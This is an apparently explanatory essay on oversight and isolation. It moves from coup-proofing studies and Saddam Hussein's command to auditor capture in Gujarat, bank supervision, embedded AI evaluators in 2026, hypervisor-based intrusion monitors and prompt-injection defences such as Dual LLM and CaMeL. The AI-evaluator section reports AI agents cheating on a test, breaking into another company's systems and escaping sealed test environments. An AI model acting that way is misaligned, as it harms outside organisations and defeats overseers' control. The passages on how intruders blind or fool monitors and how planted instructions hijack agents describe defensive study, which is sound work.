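The Wanli Emperor of Ming China is a better example because he withdrew for much longer. He stopped holding regular audiences in the late 1580s and died on the throne in 1620. He left many official posts empty and many petitions unanswered, and the government suffered for it, but no minister or eunuch took his place. This may be because officials throughout the government could still write to him. They often complained about one another and about him, so no single person controlled everything he read.

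## What happened when modern autocrats protected themselves from their officers?

Researchers have compiled lists of successful and failed coups worldwide since the mid-twentieth century. These lists let them compare rulers who fell with rulers who survived, without relying on court historians. Coup-proofing is their term for whatever a ruler does to stop people inside the state, mostly army officers, from seizing power. Of the five common measures below, two divide the officers from one another and only one isolates the ruler.

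| **Measure** | **How it should protect the ruler** | **Whom it separates** |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival armed forces** | Plotters in the army may have to fight a second force | Officers from other officers |
| **Bans on officers talking** | Plotters can't find partners | Officers from other officers |
| **Rotation** | Commanders move on before their soldiers become attached to them | Officers from their soldiers |
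| **Loyal appointments** | The ruler's relatives would fall with him | Nobody |
| **Palace guards and secret residences** | Plotters can't reach the ruler | The ruler from officers |

*Recouping after Coup-Proofing* (Brown, Fariss and McMahon, 2016) lists duplicate forces, limits on communication between branches and promotion for loyalty among the usual methods of coup-proofing. Most of the statistical work concerns the use of rival forces, which researchers call counterbalancing, so it provides more evidence about dividing agents than about isolating an overseer. Researchers may have focused on rival forces because outsiders can count a country's armed forces but can't easily find out which officers are allowed to socialize.

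### Rival forces and coups

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers with rival forces, but those rulers did not face fewer attempts. She used data on many countries' security forces over time and sixteen case studies. In an earlier paper, which Hamilton College's *De Bruin Presents on Coups and Civil War* summarises, she found that creating such forces often provoked coups.

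The difference matters because a ruler's danger depends on both how often coups are attempted and how often they succeed. Nearly half of attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. Suppose a ruler has a 10% chance of facing an attempt each year, and half of attempts succeed. His annual risk of losing power is 5%, or about 40% over ten years. If a rival force cuts the success rate to 30%, the risk falls to 3% a year, or about 26% over ten years. But if the army resents the new force and the chance of an attempt rises to 15%, the annual risk rises back to 4.5%.

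Other researchers disagree about whether rival forces reduce the number of coup attempts. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* covers coups worldwide from 1961 to 2000 and concludes that rival forces deter them. Officers mostly attempt coups they expect to win, so the observed attempts aren't a fair sample of those they considered. The paper uses a selection model to account for this. Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, mention a study that found no evidence of an effect on either attempts or their success.

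De Bruin found that rival forces lower the success rate mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist a coup, and less by making it hard for plotters to coordinate. The ruler of the three provinces tried to make coordination hard by having her governors send all their letters through the palace. De Bruin's results suggest that the ruler also needs a governor who would lose from a coup and would fight to prevent it. But De Bruin studied the effect of having rival forces, and a ban on officers talking might hinder coordination more than a second army does.

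The closest statistical evidence on a ruler's own isolation concerns his physical safety. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, examined 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that plotters were significantly more likely to succeed if they captured the leader. Presidential guards, elite units stationed near him, help prevent such captures. This is a reason for a ruler to keep armed officers at a distance, but not to stop listening to them, since he could still argue with his generals by telephone.

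### Why threatened rulers look badly protected

Rulers who expect a coup have the most reason to take precautions, so precautions can appear to cause the danger that prompted them. Suppose 100 rulers have disloyal armies and 100 have loyal ones. Precautions halve the risk of a successful coup, from 40% to 20% with a disloyal army and from 5% to 2.5% with a loyal one. If 80 of the threatened rulers and 20 of the secure ones take precautions, about 16 or 17 of those 100 will fall, compared with 12 of the 100 who take none. A simple comparison of the two groups would wrongly suggest that precautions are harmful.

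Researchers can also overestimate how much a rival force protects a ruler. Dividing an army is dangerous because officers may retaliate before the new force is ready. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) starts from this problem and examines how failed coups affect the creation of rival forces. If rulers wait until the army is too weak to object, a low number of coups afterwards may be due to that weakness rather than to the rival force.

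Researchers can adjust for a country's wealth or its past coups, but not for how frightened a ruler is or what he has heard about his generals, because they can't measure those things. The finding that rival forces make coup attempts fail may be somewhat less affected, because it comes from comparing attempts with each other. But officers who attempt a coup against a well-protected ruler may be unusually confident or desperate.

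### The cost in battle

In *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (2011), Pilster and Böhmelt argue that coup-proofing makes officers worse leaders, discourages initiative and prevents units from coordinating. They find that the more a country had coup-proofed relative to its opponent, the less effectively it fought. The comparison with the opponent matters because two armies with the same handicap may be evenly matched.

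The cost may vary within a country, which a national average can hide. *Capital gains* (2026) argues that government troops fight less effectively the further they are from the capital, and that rival forces change how much this distance matters.

Coup-proofing can also leave a ruler vulnerable to rebels, because he may be afraid to send his well-armed guard away from the palace. A strong force in the capital is therefore a poor guide to how much force he can use elsewhere. Powell (2017) studied authoritarian regimes worldwide from 1971 to 2011 and found that heavily coup-proofed regimes were considerably more likely to have a civil war when the risk of a coup was high. When that risk was low, coup-proofing made no difference to the likelihood of civil war.

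Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* compares North with South Vietnam and Iran with Iraq. It also examines how armies change during a war, which avoids some of the difficulty of comparing different countries. The defence website War on the Rocks lists the four practices she considers: promotion, training, command and the handling of information. In 1980 Iraq's army was organised to prevent coups, and it could not win the war Iraq had just started against Iran.

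Later in that war, Iraq fought much better. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, uses declassified documents to argue that this was because Saddam Hussein had changed his mind about which threats mattered most and changed how he ran the army. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between countries, because Iraq had the same leader and the same enemy throughout. But eight years of fighting must also have changed other things, such as how experienced the soldiers were.

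### Saddam Hussein's command

Saddam held full power from 1979 until an American-led invasion removed him in 2003. An American military team then spent two years interviewing Iraqi commanders and ministers and reading captured records for the Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006). Some witnesses were in detention, and all had reason to blame Saddam or his son Qusay for the defeat. The account of the fighting relies heavily on one general, Raad Hamdani, who commanded a corps of the Republican Guard. But the team could compare their testimony with documents and recordings from before the war.

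Saddam had good reason to fear his officers. Between 1936 and 1941, Iraqi officers had carried out six coups that succeeded at least temporarily. His own party had lost power in a coup in 1963 and regained it through another in 1968. He built up the Republican Guard as a counterweight to the regular army. Some Guard members took part in a failed coup in the 1990s, so he created more forces to watch the Guard. The repeated attempts and their failure fit De Bruin's results, though evidence from one country can't confirm them.

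Many of his measures divided the officers:

- He placed his forces in rings, with the regular army furthest from Baghdad and the Republican Guard closer in. Only the Special Republican Guard could enter the city, and he didn't let the army have maps of it.
- Units couldn't coordinate their plans with the units beside them. One corps commander had to send out scouts to discover where neighbouring Iraqi troops were.
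- At least five security organisations watched each senior commander, and many officers stopped meeting even socially.
- He gave the Special Republican Guard to a cousin, Barzan. According to the defence minister, Barzan was too unintelligent to threaten the regime and too timid to join anyone else's plot. Barzan spent most of the 2003 war in hiding.

Hamdani invited all the spies to his staff meetings, including those he wasn't supposed to know about, because a spy who missed one might report it as a secret gathering. He held private conversations in a walled garden.

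Saddam hid his movements but not his opinions, roughly the reverse of Han Fei's main advice. At a conference in December 1995, Hamdani argued that Iraq could no longer match the Americans and should prepare for guerrilla war. Saddam angrily accused him of thinking like an American, and the other speakers changed their talks. The air force had been about to report that it would be finished by the end of 1996, but two days later it told Saddam that its capability would grow.

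In Prendergast's model, workers tell a boss what he already believes because their pay depends on it. Saddam's subordinates had more to fear than losing pay. In 1982, he asked his ministers for candid advice about the war with Iran, and he had the health minister killed after the minister suggested that Saddam step down until there was peace.

People lied to Saddam face to face, so these false reports don't show that isolation made him ignorant. In December 2002, some Republican Guard commanders resolved to tell him how weak the army was, but his secretary warned them beforehand that they must make him happy, and they lied. Distance did remove one way of catching the lies, because Saddam had once visited units and talked to ordinary soldiers but later relied on written reports.

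Once the invasion began, Saddam isolated himself much more, moving between ordinary houses. Ministers he wanted to see had to give up their telephones and watches, change cars at secret meeting points and travel behind black curtains. These precautions protected him from air strikes, but he knew less about the battle and found it harder to direct.

By 2 April 2003, American forces were driving towards the Karbala Gap, on the southwestern approach to Baghdad. At an emergency meeting, the defence minister relayed an order from Saddam, who would be unavailable for the next two days. Saddam had decided that the southern attack was a trick and that the main attack would come from Jordan. Hamdani explained that this was wrong. The army's chief of staff replied that they must all be "100 percent with Saddam", and the Republican Guard's chief of staff blamed Hamdani for the losses because he had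 moved troops without permission. Hamdani had secretly sent two battalions across the Euphrates to guard the gap, despite Saddam's order that the Republican Guard stay east of the river.

Saddam's mistake was based on evidence as well as flattery. American special forces were active in the western desert, Iraq had lost monitoring stations near the Jordanian border, and Russian intelligence had reported that an American division was on its way to Jordan. An accessible ruler might have made the same mistake but would have been easier to correct.

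It is also hard to say how much coup-proofing contributed to the defeat. The al-Nida Division was the best equipped in the country, and because its commander came from Saddam's home area of Tikrit, he could train his soldiers largely as he liked and contact other commanders. The division never fought American ground troops, yet air attacks and desertion reduced it from 13,000 soldiers to fewer than 1,000. The Joint Center's team thought that Hamdani's alternative plan would probably have caused many more American casualties without changing the outcome.

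Saddam's precautions protected him from the danger he feared most, since no officer overthrew him in his almost 24 years in power. They did much less to help Iraq defend itself, a goal he ranked below his own security after 1991.

### Officers who inherit the war

McMahon and Slantchev dispute the guardianship dilemma, arguing that officers who overthrow a ruler must then defeat her enemies. A simplified version of their argument, with invented numbers, shows how this can keep a strong army loyal.

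Suppose a governor values the throne at 100 gold and his present post at 50. He has a 60% chance of defeating the palace guard and gets nothing if he fails. In peacetime, marching on the capital is worth 60 gold to him on average, so he marches.

Now suppose the neighbouring state is about to invade, and the governor will lose everything if the frontier falls. A united country would hold the frontier 80% of the time, but one weakened by a coup would hold it only 50%. Staying loyal is now worth 0.8 × 50 = 40 gold and marching is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30 gold, so he stays loyal even though he is as strong as before.

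More generally, he marches only if:

p × c × V > u × w

Here p is the officer's chance of winning the coup, V is the value of the throne and w is the value of his post. The chance of holding the frontier is u if he stays loyal and c after a successful coup. The usual version of the dilemma includes only p, V and w. A stronger enemy makes loyalty more attractive if it reduces c by a larger proportion than it reduces u.

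McMahon and Slantchev argue that disloyalty can still occur if the ruler and the army disagree about how serious the threat is. Suppose the ruler expects an invasion, but the governor's scouts have seen the enemy go home. She trusts him with a large army because she thinks he has more to gain from loyalty than from rebellion, but he knows that nothing would stop him from rebelling.

The available evidence partly supports the model. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, analysed the timing of coups and found that the risk declines during prolonged wars between states. McMahon and Slantchev also cite a study that found fewer coups during international crises. But Talmadge and Piplani explain the decline differently from the model. They argue that war closes off many of the ways officers plot and carry out coups. An officer at the front may be loyal, or he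 may just be too far from the capital to attempt one. Rulers who fear their officers may also avoid starting wars.

Iraq's war with Iran fits McMahon and Slantchev's argument. Saddam allowed his army to become more effective once he worried more about the enemy, and he survived. The invasion of 2003 fits it less well. The Americans wanted to remove Saddam and had been trying to win over his generals, so a general who overthrew him might have ended the war instead of having to fight it.

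In the example, if the neighbour would go home once the ruler was gone, marching would again be worth 60 gold and staying loyal 40. An enemy hostile only to the ruler can therefore make a coup more attractive. So Saddam's fear of a coup on the eve of an invasion was less irrational than it looks, even though he underestimated the invasion itself.

When defeat is almost certain, an officer may gain little from either loyalty or a coup, so he may leave. McMahon and Slantchev's argument implies that a ruler is safest from officers who have a reasonable chance of winning a war under her but a poor chance without her.

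### Promises that supporters can enforce

Rival forces and bans on talking are meant to make it harder for officers to act together against a ruler. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a leader can gain by making such joint action easier. His model concerns leaders who need supporters to win power and are tempted to break their promises to them afterwards.

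Suppose a claimant to the throne needs ten commanders, and the throne is worth 300 gold to her. During the struggle, each commander adds 5 percentage points to her chance of winning, which is worth 15 gold to her, so she promises each of them 10 gold. Once she has won, losing one commander would reduce her chance of keeping the throne by only 2 points, worth 6 gold. If each commander cares only about his own payment, she gains 4 gold by not paying one of them. The commanders foresee this and don't join her.

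Now suppose all ten commanders will abandon her if she cheats any of them. That would reduce her chance of keeping the throne by 60 percentage points, a loss worth 180 gold to her. Cheating one saves 10 gold, and cheating all ten saves only 100, so she keeps her promises. The commanders can believe her because together they could bring her down.

Myerson calls such a group a court. He finds that absolute leaders, whom no third party can judge, can recruit only limited support, and that leaders do better with a court that could bring them down. Under stricter assumptions about how people might renegotiate, leaders without such a court can't recruit any supporters.

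Some later research on dictatorships is consistent with this. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, observe that regimes founded by rebels usually last a very long time. They attribute this to power-sharing with military commanders, whose promises to one another are credible because they fought together. But a rebel army that wins a long war may also have destroyed its rivals, which would help it stay in power however its leaders treated one another. Meng, in *Accessing the State*, argues that institutions restrain a dictator only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which makes them potential challengers. On this account, a council that meets regularly but controls nothing wouldn't restrain a dictator.

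Saddam did the opposite. In 1979, he had 66 senior party members executed and replaced them with people who depended on him. He then ruled for almost 24 years, so a ruler can survive long without a court. Myerson's claim is about how much support such a ruler can recruit, so Saddam's long rule doesn't refute it. Hamdani recalled that many of Saddam's relatives had promised to fight for his honour in 2003 and then did not. However, they might have fled from a hopeless war even under a ruler who kept his promises.

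Myerson's argument implies that officers have less reason to trust a ruler who forbids them to talk to one another. If she cheats one governor, the others can punish the ruler only if they hear about it and agree on what to do. When all their letters pass through the palace, she can cheat them one at a time. But if she lets them talk freely, they can use the same conversations to plan a coup, even when she has kept every promise.

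## What happens when inspectors are kept apart from those they inspect?

A ruler's inspectors are captured when they quietly begin to serve the people they inspect. Lists of coups don't record this, but researchers can often detect it by having someone else check an inspector's work. If he reports that a factory's smoke is clean, a second person can measure the smoke from the same chimney a week later. Governments and researchers can also vary the contact between the two sides by changing who chooses the inspector, who pays him or how far away he works.

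As in Tirole's factory, the people under inspection can't seize power from whoever sent the inspector, so we can learn about capture from studies of inspection, but little about armed revolt.

### Factories that hired their own auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Many of these plants hired and paid private audit firms. The auditors visited a plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

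An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, but a plant could still look for a lenient auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

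The researchers sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants again. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne dust, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% in the engineers' readings. Readings just below the limit would not attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

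### Changing who chose and paid the auditor

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They drew lots to put about half of the plants under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from colleges that never audited these plants measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning.
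- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from roughly 29% of readings to 5%. Some lying continued under the new rules, as auditors still placed 39% of plants just below the dust limit, where the engineers found only 14%.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them than at those that had. This suggests that the reform didn't work just by attracting more honest auditors.

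About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

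The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because most of the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution exceeded the limit by less than 50%. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely.

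The experiment can't show how much each rule contributed, because the plants received them all together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the rules depended on one another. An auditor could have taken the higher fee and still filed a false report if nobody re-checked his work, and he would still have gained from a reputation for leniency if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

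They estimated the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though they call these figures tentative. They also warn that the engineers might collude with auditors over a longer period. In January 2015 the regulator issued new guidelines based on the study, according to IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research centre that helped fund the study.

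This reform separated auditors from the plants' money, but they still went inside the plants, took samples from the boilers and drains, and arranged their visits in advance. So the experiment supports limiting opportunities for favours without restricting the flow of information. The ruler of the three provinces could do something similar by drawing lots to decide where each inspector goes, paying all of them from her own treasury, and sending a second person to repeat some of their counts.

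### What local knowledge was worth

The regulator in Gujarat also had its own inspectors, who normally chose which plants to visit. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of adding visits that the inspectors did not choose. The study covered 960 plants, including those in the audit experiment. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for half the plants and assigned the extra visits at random.

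Compliance rose only slightly. The researchers thought poor targeting was to blame, because the extra visits, which were random, found fewer extreme violators than the visits that inspectors chose for themselves. It seems less likely that officials ignored what the extra visits found. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) reports that the officials who decided on penalties didn't know which plants were in the group with extra visits, and it finds no sign that they treated the two groups differently.

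When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they visited half of them less than once a year and might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. Using a model, the researchers estimated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

An invented example shows how the difference can be so large. Suppose an inspector can visit two of ten plants. Two of the plants are filthy, and each would cut 30 tonnes of pollution after a visit. The other eight would cut 5 tonnes each. An inspector who knows which plants are filthy can cut pollution by 60 tonnes. If he picks two plants at random, he can expect to cut only 20.

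Letting the inspector choose which plants to visit also gives them a reason to bribe him. If the filthy plants pay him to go elsewhere, he visits two of the cleaner ones and cuts pollution by only 10 tonnes. In this example, letting him choose is still better than drawing lots unless the chance that he is corrupt exceeds 80%.

The researchers' estimate for Gujarat comes from a model that assumes the regulator tries to reduce pollution as much as it can, an assumption this example highlights. A regulator whose inspectors chose plants for other reasons might do much worse. Duflo and colleagues also found that the inspectors had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

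Drawing lots helped in the audit experiment but did little in the inspection experiment because it was used to choose auditors in the first and plants to visit in the second. Assigning auditors at random lost little knowledge, since any competent auditor can measure a chimney, but choosing plants at random ignored what inspectors had learned about them. The ruler could therefore choose inspectors by lot and still let someone with local knowledge decide which provinces they visit. She might also choose a few visits by lot, in case that person has been bribed.

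### Bank supervisors who moved further away

An inspector can measure a factory's smoke in a day, but a supervisor who wants to know whether a bank is lending recklessly may learn more from talking to its managers. Economists call knowledge that is hard to put into a report "soft information."

Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, studied the effects of a US bank regulator closing some of its local offices. Compared with similar banks in the same place at the same time, the banks those offices had supervised then paid out more cash, borrowed more relative to their own funds and lent more, all of which raised their risk of failure.

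Closing an office can change who supervises a bank as well as how far away they are, so the disruption itself might have caused the effects. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2017) report in an earlier account, *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?*, that the effects were stronger where the closure lengthened the drive between the bank and its regulator. This suggests that distance explains at least part of the effects.

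Banks whose local office had closed took extra risks, and Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, found that these banks suffered larger loan losses and failed more often during the financial crisis of 2008–09. Supervisors who worked nearby had made banks set money aside for bad loans sooner and had restricted large cash payouts. They had also given advice that improved the banks' returns relative to their risk, so at least some of the contact that might have led to capture was useful to both sides.

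Gopalan and colleagues concluded that the benefits of local supervision outweighed any conflicts of interest. This doesn't rule out capture, because nearby supervisors may have been somewhat too friendly with their banks and still have done better than supervisors in a distant office. The regulator also chose which offices to close, and comparing banks in the same place may not account for every difference that influenced its choice.

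An overseer can try to keep inspectors from befriending those they inspect by assigning or rotating them, without moving them further away. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli studied a reform that broke the connections between auditors and mayors by assigning auditors at random instead of letting local politicians appoint their own municipalities' auditors.

Rotation alone may achieve less. Gujarat's original system already required plants to change auditors after three years, and false reports were still common, presumably because each new auditor also wanted the plant's business. Rotation can also waste what an auditor has learned about a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books.

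To illustrate how pay and rotation interact, suppose an honest inspector finds 40% of a governor's hidden tax in his first year, 60% in his second and 80% in his third, as he gets to know the province. A captured inspector finds none. If the governor pays the salary, the chance that the inspector is captured is zero in the first year, 10% in the second and 50% in the third. If the ruler pays it, the chance is zero in the first two years and 10% in the third.

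| **Inspector stays for** | **Average share of hidden tax found if the governor pays** | **Average share found if the ruler pays** |
|---|---|---|
| **1 year** | 40% | 40% |
| **2 years** | 47% | 50% |
| **3 years** | 45% | 57% |

With these numbers, the ruler should replace the inspector after two years if the governor pays him. If she pays him herself, she does better to keep him for at least three years, which lets her benefit from his experience for longer.

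### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies began to face a similar choice in 2026. Outside groups already tested their systems, often just before release, but several incidents increased the pressure for closer scrutiny. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes two. AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, while trying to cheat on a test. Anthropic's Claude models escaped test environments that were supposed to be sealed and got into outside organisations' systems.

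On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised to do the same. Later that month both companies and four others signed a voluntary White House document. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the document commits the signatories to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

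In this arrangement, the AI company is like the factory, and the evaluators inspect it mainly on behalf of a public that can't see inside.

Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator and said it would fund the work directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Nothing suggests that Accenture has misreported anything. But a company that chooses and pays its inspector has the same kind of hold over it that Gujarat's plants had over their auditors, and having other business to offer strengthens that hold.

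On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had started work inside the company. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a system with three levels and says only METR has reached the highest. Evaluators need Anthropic's permission to publish at the lowest level but not at the middle one.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, as reported in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, with Apollo's terms at OpenAI, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

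| | **METR at Anthropic** | **Apollo at OpenAI** |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people for four months |
| **Access** | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
| **Publication** | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports |
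| **Redactions** | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| **If the evaluator objects** | METR can say publicly that the cuts were excessive | Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions |

Thezvi welcomes OpenAI's agreements and its choice of partners, but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because evaluators don't get the same access as employees. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House document and didn't mention the earlier pledge.

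The bank studies give some reason to prefer evaluators inside the company to evaluators who see only a finished model. In conversation, staff may mention worries that they would never put in a report. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with a colleague. At OpenAI, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company decide whether some of the evidence about itself is published. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse.

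Conversations with outside evaluators are useful only if employees feel safe having them. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with the evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would matter even if OpenAI's account is correct.

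Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, though it concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Regulators send examiners whether or not the bank wants them, whereas Anthropic invited METR. According to Clubic, Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, meaning that they own no shares in the company and don't depend on it for money or operations. That removes the kind of payment that corrupted Gujarat's auditors. But a nonprofit that takes no money still needs the company's permission to return, and it may worry that the company will refuse after a harsh report.

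Random assignment would reduce that worry, but it needs a pool of evaluators who can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of its experiment, while only a handful of groups can currently evaluate advanced AI. Whoever made the assignments would also have to be independent of the companies.

Re-checking AI evaluations is also harder than re-checking pollution audits in Gujarat, where engineers measured the pollution itself. A second evaluator could repeat some of METR's tests to see whether METR had reported them honestly. That would help to detect capture, but it wouldn't show whether the tests were any good. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative about a model outside the settings in which researchers tested it.

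An honest and accurate report may change little unless it has consequences. In Gujarat, the plants that cleaned up most were those whose electricity the regulator was likely to cut off. Compliance with the White House document is voluntary, and an embedded evaluator who finds something alarming can publish it but can't stop the company from going ahead.

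## How do software systems shield a controller from the parts it directs?

A program that watches a computer for intruders can run on that computer or elsewhere on the network. *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) describes the trade-off. A monitor on the computer can inspect its memory, files and running programs, but an intruder who takes over the computer can blind the monitor or make it send misleading reports. A monitor elsewhere on the network is much harder to attack, but it can inspect only the traffic in and out of the computer, so an intruder can hide from it more easily.

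An intruder can therefore defeat a monitor by tampering with it or by disguising what he is doing. Keeping the monitor at a distance from the system it watches protects it from tampering but makes disguise easier, much as a closed palace protects a ruler from persuasion but leaves her less able to notice a plot.

### Watching from underneath

Garfinkel and Rosenblum wanted a monitor that was hard to attack and still had a good view of the computer it watched. They ran that computer as a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. A thin layer of software, now usually called a hypervisor, controls everything that passes between the simulated computer and the real hardware. The hypervisor gives the monitor the contents of the virtual machine's memory. The monitor itself runs outside the virtual machine, so even an intruder who controls the whole virtual machine can't reach it.

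This is close to pure one-way observation, but the monitor still has to read data that an intruder may have written. Garfinkel and Rosenblum warned that such data could mislead the monitor or even crash it. They recommended separating the monitor from the hypervisor too, so that an intruder who corrupted the monitor could at worst halt the monitored machine.

The hypervisor can also suspend the virtual machine at any moment, for example while a faulty monitor restarts, so that the machine can't act unmonitored. The ruler of the three provinces lacks this advantage because her governors can still act while she sleeps.

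Raw memory is hard to interpret because it is just a long series of numbers. To check whether an intruder has altered the program that handles remote logins, for example, the monitor has to locate that program in memory and determine which parts of it are on disk instead. The operating system, which manages the computer's other programs, keeps track of this, but an intruder may control the operating system. So Garfinkel and Rosenblum gave their monitor separate information about how that particular operating system arranges its memory. Each operating system needs a different version, and an intruder who changes the arrangement can cause the monitor to misread memory. The monitor could still search memory for known malicious code, which requires fewer assumptions.

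One check in their prototype, the "lie detector", queried the computer for a list of running programs and compared the list with what it found in memory. A mismatch suggested tampering, wherever the intruder had made the change. The engineers in Gujarat caught dishonest auditors in a similar way, by re-measuring factory smoke. An overseer with a limited view can still learn a lot from reports she doesn't trust, as long as she can check some of them.

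This protection depends on the hypervisor being hard to break into. Garfinkel and Rosenblum thought it would be, because a hypervisor does much less than an operating system, and researchers had built some with only about 30,000 lines of code. Adding features to the hypervisor to help the monitor increases the risk of mistakes in the one part that has to be secure.

### A planner that never reads its mail

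An AI agent that handles email is harder to protect, because its orders and its data both arrive as text. In prompt injection, someone puts instructions into text that an AI system should treat only as data, and the system follows them. The programmer Simon Willison argues that no known method reliably makes a language model obey one part of its text and ignore instructions in another. He also thinks a filter that catches 99% of attacks is not enough, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

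In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Willison proposed dividing the agent into two language models, a planner and a reader. The planner takes the user's request and can use tools, such as a program that sends email, but it never receives text from outside sources. The reader processes that text and has no tools. The planner refers to the reader's results by label, so it can have a summary displayed without receiving the summary's text.

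The ruler could do something similar by writing her orders, with blanks in them, before the governors' letters arrive. A clerk who can't issue orders would then read the letters and fill in the blanks. A letter might change what goes into a blank, but it couldn't add an order.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that isolating the planner may not stop an attacker from changing the data that goes into an otherwise correct action. For example, a misleading letter could still put the wrong name in a blank. CaMeL, introduced in Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), therefore also tracks where each piece of data came from.

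### One task in CaMeL

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The planner has seen only this request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, has the reader find Bob's address in it, and sends the reminder to that address.
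2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
3. The reader finds the address. The interpreter gives the address the same tag, because it came from the email.
4. The interpreter checks its rules before sending anything. They always let it fetch email, but they let it send email only to a trusted recipient. If the user's settings don't already cover this address, the interpreter can ask her to approve it.

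The interpreter is a gatekeeper, but it is ordinary software that applies fixed rules, so nobody can persuade it as they might persuade the ruler's secretary.

Someone still has to write good rules for it. Willison says the thought of users having to do this makes him "deeply nervous", because he finds such policies hard to think through even after two decades of work in application security.

### How many attacks it stops

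In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured how well CaMeL protects teams of AI agents in which one agent gives parts of a task to several specialised ones. They tested five language models, each on 949 tasks with instructions planted in the data. They switched off the rules about where data may go, so the results measure the effect of isolating the planner.

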